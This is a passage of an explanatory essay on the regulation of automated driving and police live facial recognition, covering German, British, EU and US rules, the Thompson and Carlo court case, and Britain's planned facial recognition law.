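In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. Developers also may not offset one victim against another, although the commission thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not, and the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. By setting these rules, the commission accepted the behaviour claim, but it rejected the reasoning claim because it did not think software could replace the judgement of a morally responsible driver in a genuine dilemma.

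Germany wrote part of this into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. A driverless car must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering someone, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The Act also covers cases like Lin's fallen branch, where the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule. The car must then stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. The manufacturer must document that the vehicle can do all this before the federal motor authority will grant a permit.

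A manufacturer can easily show that its planning software receives no information about age. But if the cameras detected children later than adults because children are smaller, the car would still hit more children. To rule this out, a regulator would need separate test results for children and adults, like the National Physical Laboratory's results for different groups.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 concentrates on overall safety. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but it is harder to apply because nobody knows how many miles careful drivers travel. A company must satisfy the government that its vehicle can drive itself safely and legally,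 and giving false safety information is an offence. The Act left the content of the principles to ministers, who asked for evidence on them in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The United Nations, the American federal government, California and Texas ask for different kinds of proof.

| Rules | Conduct required | Proof accepted |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | The system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. | The approval authority audits the manufacturer's documents and tests the car. |
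| US federal law | The vehicle must meet federal equipment and crash standards and have no defect that creates an unreasonable risk. | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. |
| California | The car must obey traffic law. Since July 2026 police can report violations to the company, which must also direct its cars away from an emergency within two minutes of an official message. | The company tests the car and certifies that it is safe, and the state grants a permit. |
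| Texas, since May 2026 | The car must be able to obey traffic law and to reach a safe state if its system fails. | The company gives the state a written statement, and the state can suspend its authorisation. |

In early 2026 a UN working party also endorsed a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It relies on a safety case, in which the company must explain why it considers the car safe before anyone is exposed to it. Texas largely accepts the company's assurance that the car is safe and acts if something goes wrong. The Texan approach costs less and gets safe cars onto the road sooner, but a mistake may not be discovered until it injures someone.

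Of the four sets of rules, American federal law comes closest to requiring only that a car work as designed. But it also covers designs that themselves create an unreasonable risk. If a company deliberately programmed its cars to pass very close to cyclists, NHTSA could treat this as a defect even though the software worked as intended. None of the four specifies how to divide a small risk between a cyclist and an oncoming driver.

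### Live face matching in the European Union

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is preventing a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life. The third is finding suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

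Even then, the member state must have passed a law allowing such use. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and persuade a judge or an independent authority that the use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency they can start before getting approval, but they must apply within 24 hours, and stop and delete the data if the application is rejected. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the match.

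In a country with the necessary law, a judge might well allow the police van to search for the 20 suspects in the series of knifepoint robberies, because armed robbery is on the list of offences. But the police could not load their usual watchlist of 18,000 people, because the exceptions cover only people they are specifically looking for. Theft, the most common offence among British facial recognition arrests, is not on the list. These restrictions would apply even if the system never made a mistake. This is close to the moral argument about the van at a demonstration, where greater accuracy makes the wrong worse.

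### The challenge by Thompson and Carlo

Britain has no comparable statute, so people who object to the cameras have had to rely on general human rights law. On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past police cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring him. The officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints, according to the judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). A stricter threshold might not have prevented the alert, since brothers can look very alike, but the officers could have acted on their doubts sooner.

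Thompson brought a claim in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The Metropolitan Police replaced its policy that September and later paid Thompson a settlement. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* reports that the new policy removed some broad categories from the watchlists, including victims and associates of people already on them. The case therefore led to changes before it reached a full hearing, but because the policy had changed, the court ruled only on the new one and not on the one in force when the police stopped Thompson.

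Under the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with someone's private life only "in accordance with the law". The rules must let people reasonably foresee when police may do so, and must not let officers decide arbitrarily. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because their rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Thompson and Carlo argued that London's new policy had a similar fault. Their expert calculated that its definition of a crime hotspot would allow cameras in 85 per cent of London, or 62 per cent on a later calculation.

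Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They held that a rule can cover a large area without being arbitrary, so the percentages did not help the claim. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists three permitted uses: in hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. Before each deployment, officers must consider whether it is proportionate and whether it might keep people away from lawful protests.

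The judges did not decide whether the police should use the cameras, because they said the merits of the technology were not a question for the court. Thompson and Carlo had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and their lawyer barely developed the argument about racial discrimination. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) covers the significant questions that this narrow challenge left unanswered. In terms of Macnish's principles, the court checked that the policy requires officers to consider whether a deployment is proportionate, but did not check whether they judge this correctly. Thompson decided to appeal.

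The judges also made a doubtful factual assumption: if a watchlist could locate some people in an area, adding people with no connection to the area would not intrude further on the innocent. But false alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the list. According to the judgment, there was one false alert per 33,435 faces in roughly the first eight months of 2024. The Metropolitan Police have since reduced the rate to about one in 270,000. A long list therefore has a small effect in London at present, but the effect would be larger with worse software.

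### The British plan for a new law

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced a law specifically about police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes an independent regulator, a legal code of practice, and rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Police would have to base deployments on intelligence, keep them proportionate, and use the technology only when they believed wanted people could be in the area.

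That last condition is weak if the watchlist is long. Suppose each person on a list of 18,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of visiting a street on Saturday. The police could expect 18 of them, so they could honestly say that wanted people might be there. If the list held only the 20 robbery suspects, with the same odds, the chance that any of them would come would be about 2 per cent. A force could satisfy the condition almost anywhere by making its list longer. Parliament could avoid this by requiring a reason to expect particular people, as the London policy already does for its deployments based on specific intelligence.

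The regulator may also have less power than some reports suggest. Biometric Update writes that it will be able to pause deployments, but the Home Office says that, in extreme cases, the regulator could take enforcement action that might lead a court to issue an injunction against a police force. California's DMV banned driverless Waymos from freeways itself, within a week of the latest incidents. A British regulator that had to persuade a court first might take longer, although the court would give the police a chance to respond.

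The promise to test for bias does not define bias. The Home Office calls its new software for retrospective searches "without bias", but the laboratory found that, at a very high threshold, the software recognised people from some groups significantly more often than others. A useful legal standard would specify the threshold, the size of the database, the kinds of error and the largest acceptable difference between groups. Otherwise a force could pass the test at one setting and use the software at another.

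William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in the code, and whether the regulator will have enough money and expertise. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice offer little legal accountability if the police break them, and wants the government to stop expanding the technology until the safeguards exist. This seems a fair request for new sites and purposes, since the government itself says the present rules are a patchwork that needs replacing. That is a weaker argument for switching off existing cameras, because some of the arrests they lead to are important.

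Computer Weekly's *Civil society* describes stricter proposals that 12 rights groups published before the plan came out. The groups want a judge or an independent authority to approve each deployment. Police would have to show that the person they were looking for would be there and that other ways of finding that person had failed. The groups would allow live cameras only for threats to life and for finding suspects in serious crimes, missing people, and victims of kidnapping or trafficking. The proposals would bring Britain's rules close to the EU's.

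The government prefers a broader test. In its response to the consultation, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, it says that the seriousness of a crime should be only one factor, alongside the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights. This is reasonable in principle, because a brief search for a thief might intrude less than a month of scanning for a murderer. But a test with several factors gives the people who apply it more room to reach the answer they want. The same article reports that the government plans to use live cameras for general immigration enforcement, and that its watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa, which is a civil matter. Webster said that nobody had consulted him about this and that it fell outside his remit. The planned framework would cover other public bodies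 as well as the police, so Parliament could close that gap.

### Whether compliance is enough

Nearly all these texts adopt the behaviour claim, although much of what they regulate is the conduct of companies and police officers. None adopts the reasoning claim. The German statute comes closest because it requires a car to put human life above property, but engineers can set that priority in advance. For face matching, the law assigns the important judgements to people.

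A carmaker might say that its car need only obey the law, provided that legislators have already weighed everyone's interests. German traffic law partly meets this condition. Drivers must leave a cyclist at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere when passing, so a car without that much room has to wait. They may overtake only if they can rule out obstructing oncoming traffic.

Software, however, can never completely rule anything out. An engineer has to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of an unseen oncoming car is low enough, or whether it must be one in 100 million. Over ten million overtakings, the looser limit would allow about ten such encounters, and the stricter one would probably allow none. The British Act requires only an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. Compliance therefore determines how wide a gap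 the car needs, but not how low the chance of an unseen oncoming car must be before it pulls out.

Companies have good reason to obey legal prohibitions, even ones they think mistaken, because laws are public, apply to everyone and come from people whom voters can remove. A carmaker that thought children's lives mattered more than adults' would have no right to impose that view on German streets. One could argue for the same reasons that companies should not fill gaps in the law with their own morality, but where the law does not specify a number, the company still has to choose one and cannot justify its choice by citing the law.

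The opposite view is that law is only a compromise between people who want different things. The EU's rules on live face matching fit this view well. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban, while national governments wanted exceptions for their police, and they settled on a list of permitted purposes. Nobody has to believe that scanning a crowd becomes right once the suspect's crime carries four years in prison rather than three. But people who disagree about surveillance still need a common rule, and a compromise can give them a reason to follow it even if it isn't the best one.

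A rule that allows the police to use facial recognition doesn't give them much reason to do everything it permits. Holgate and Farbey found that London's policy was lawful, but the police can still leave the van at the station when they are unlikely to find anyone, or shorten the watchlist before they go out. An officer who doubts a match can also let the man go, even if she is legally entitled to keep questioning him.
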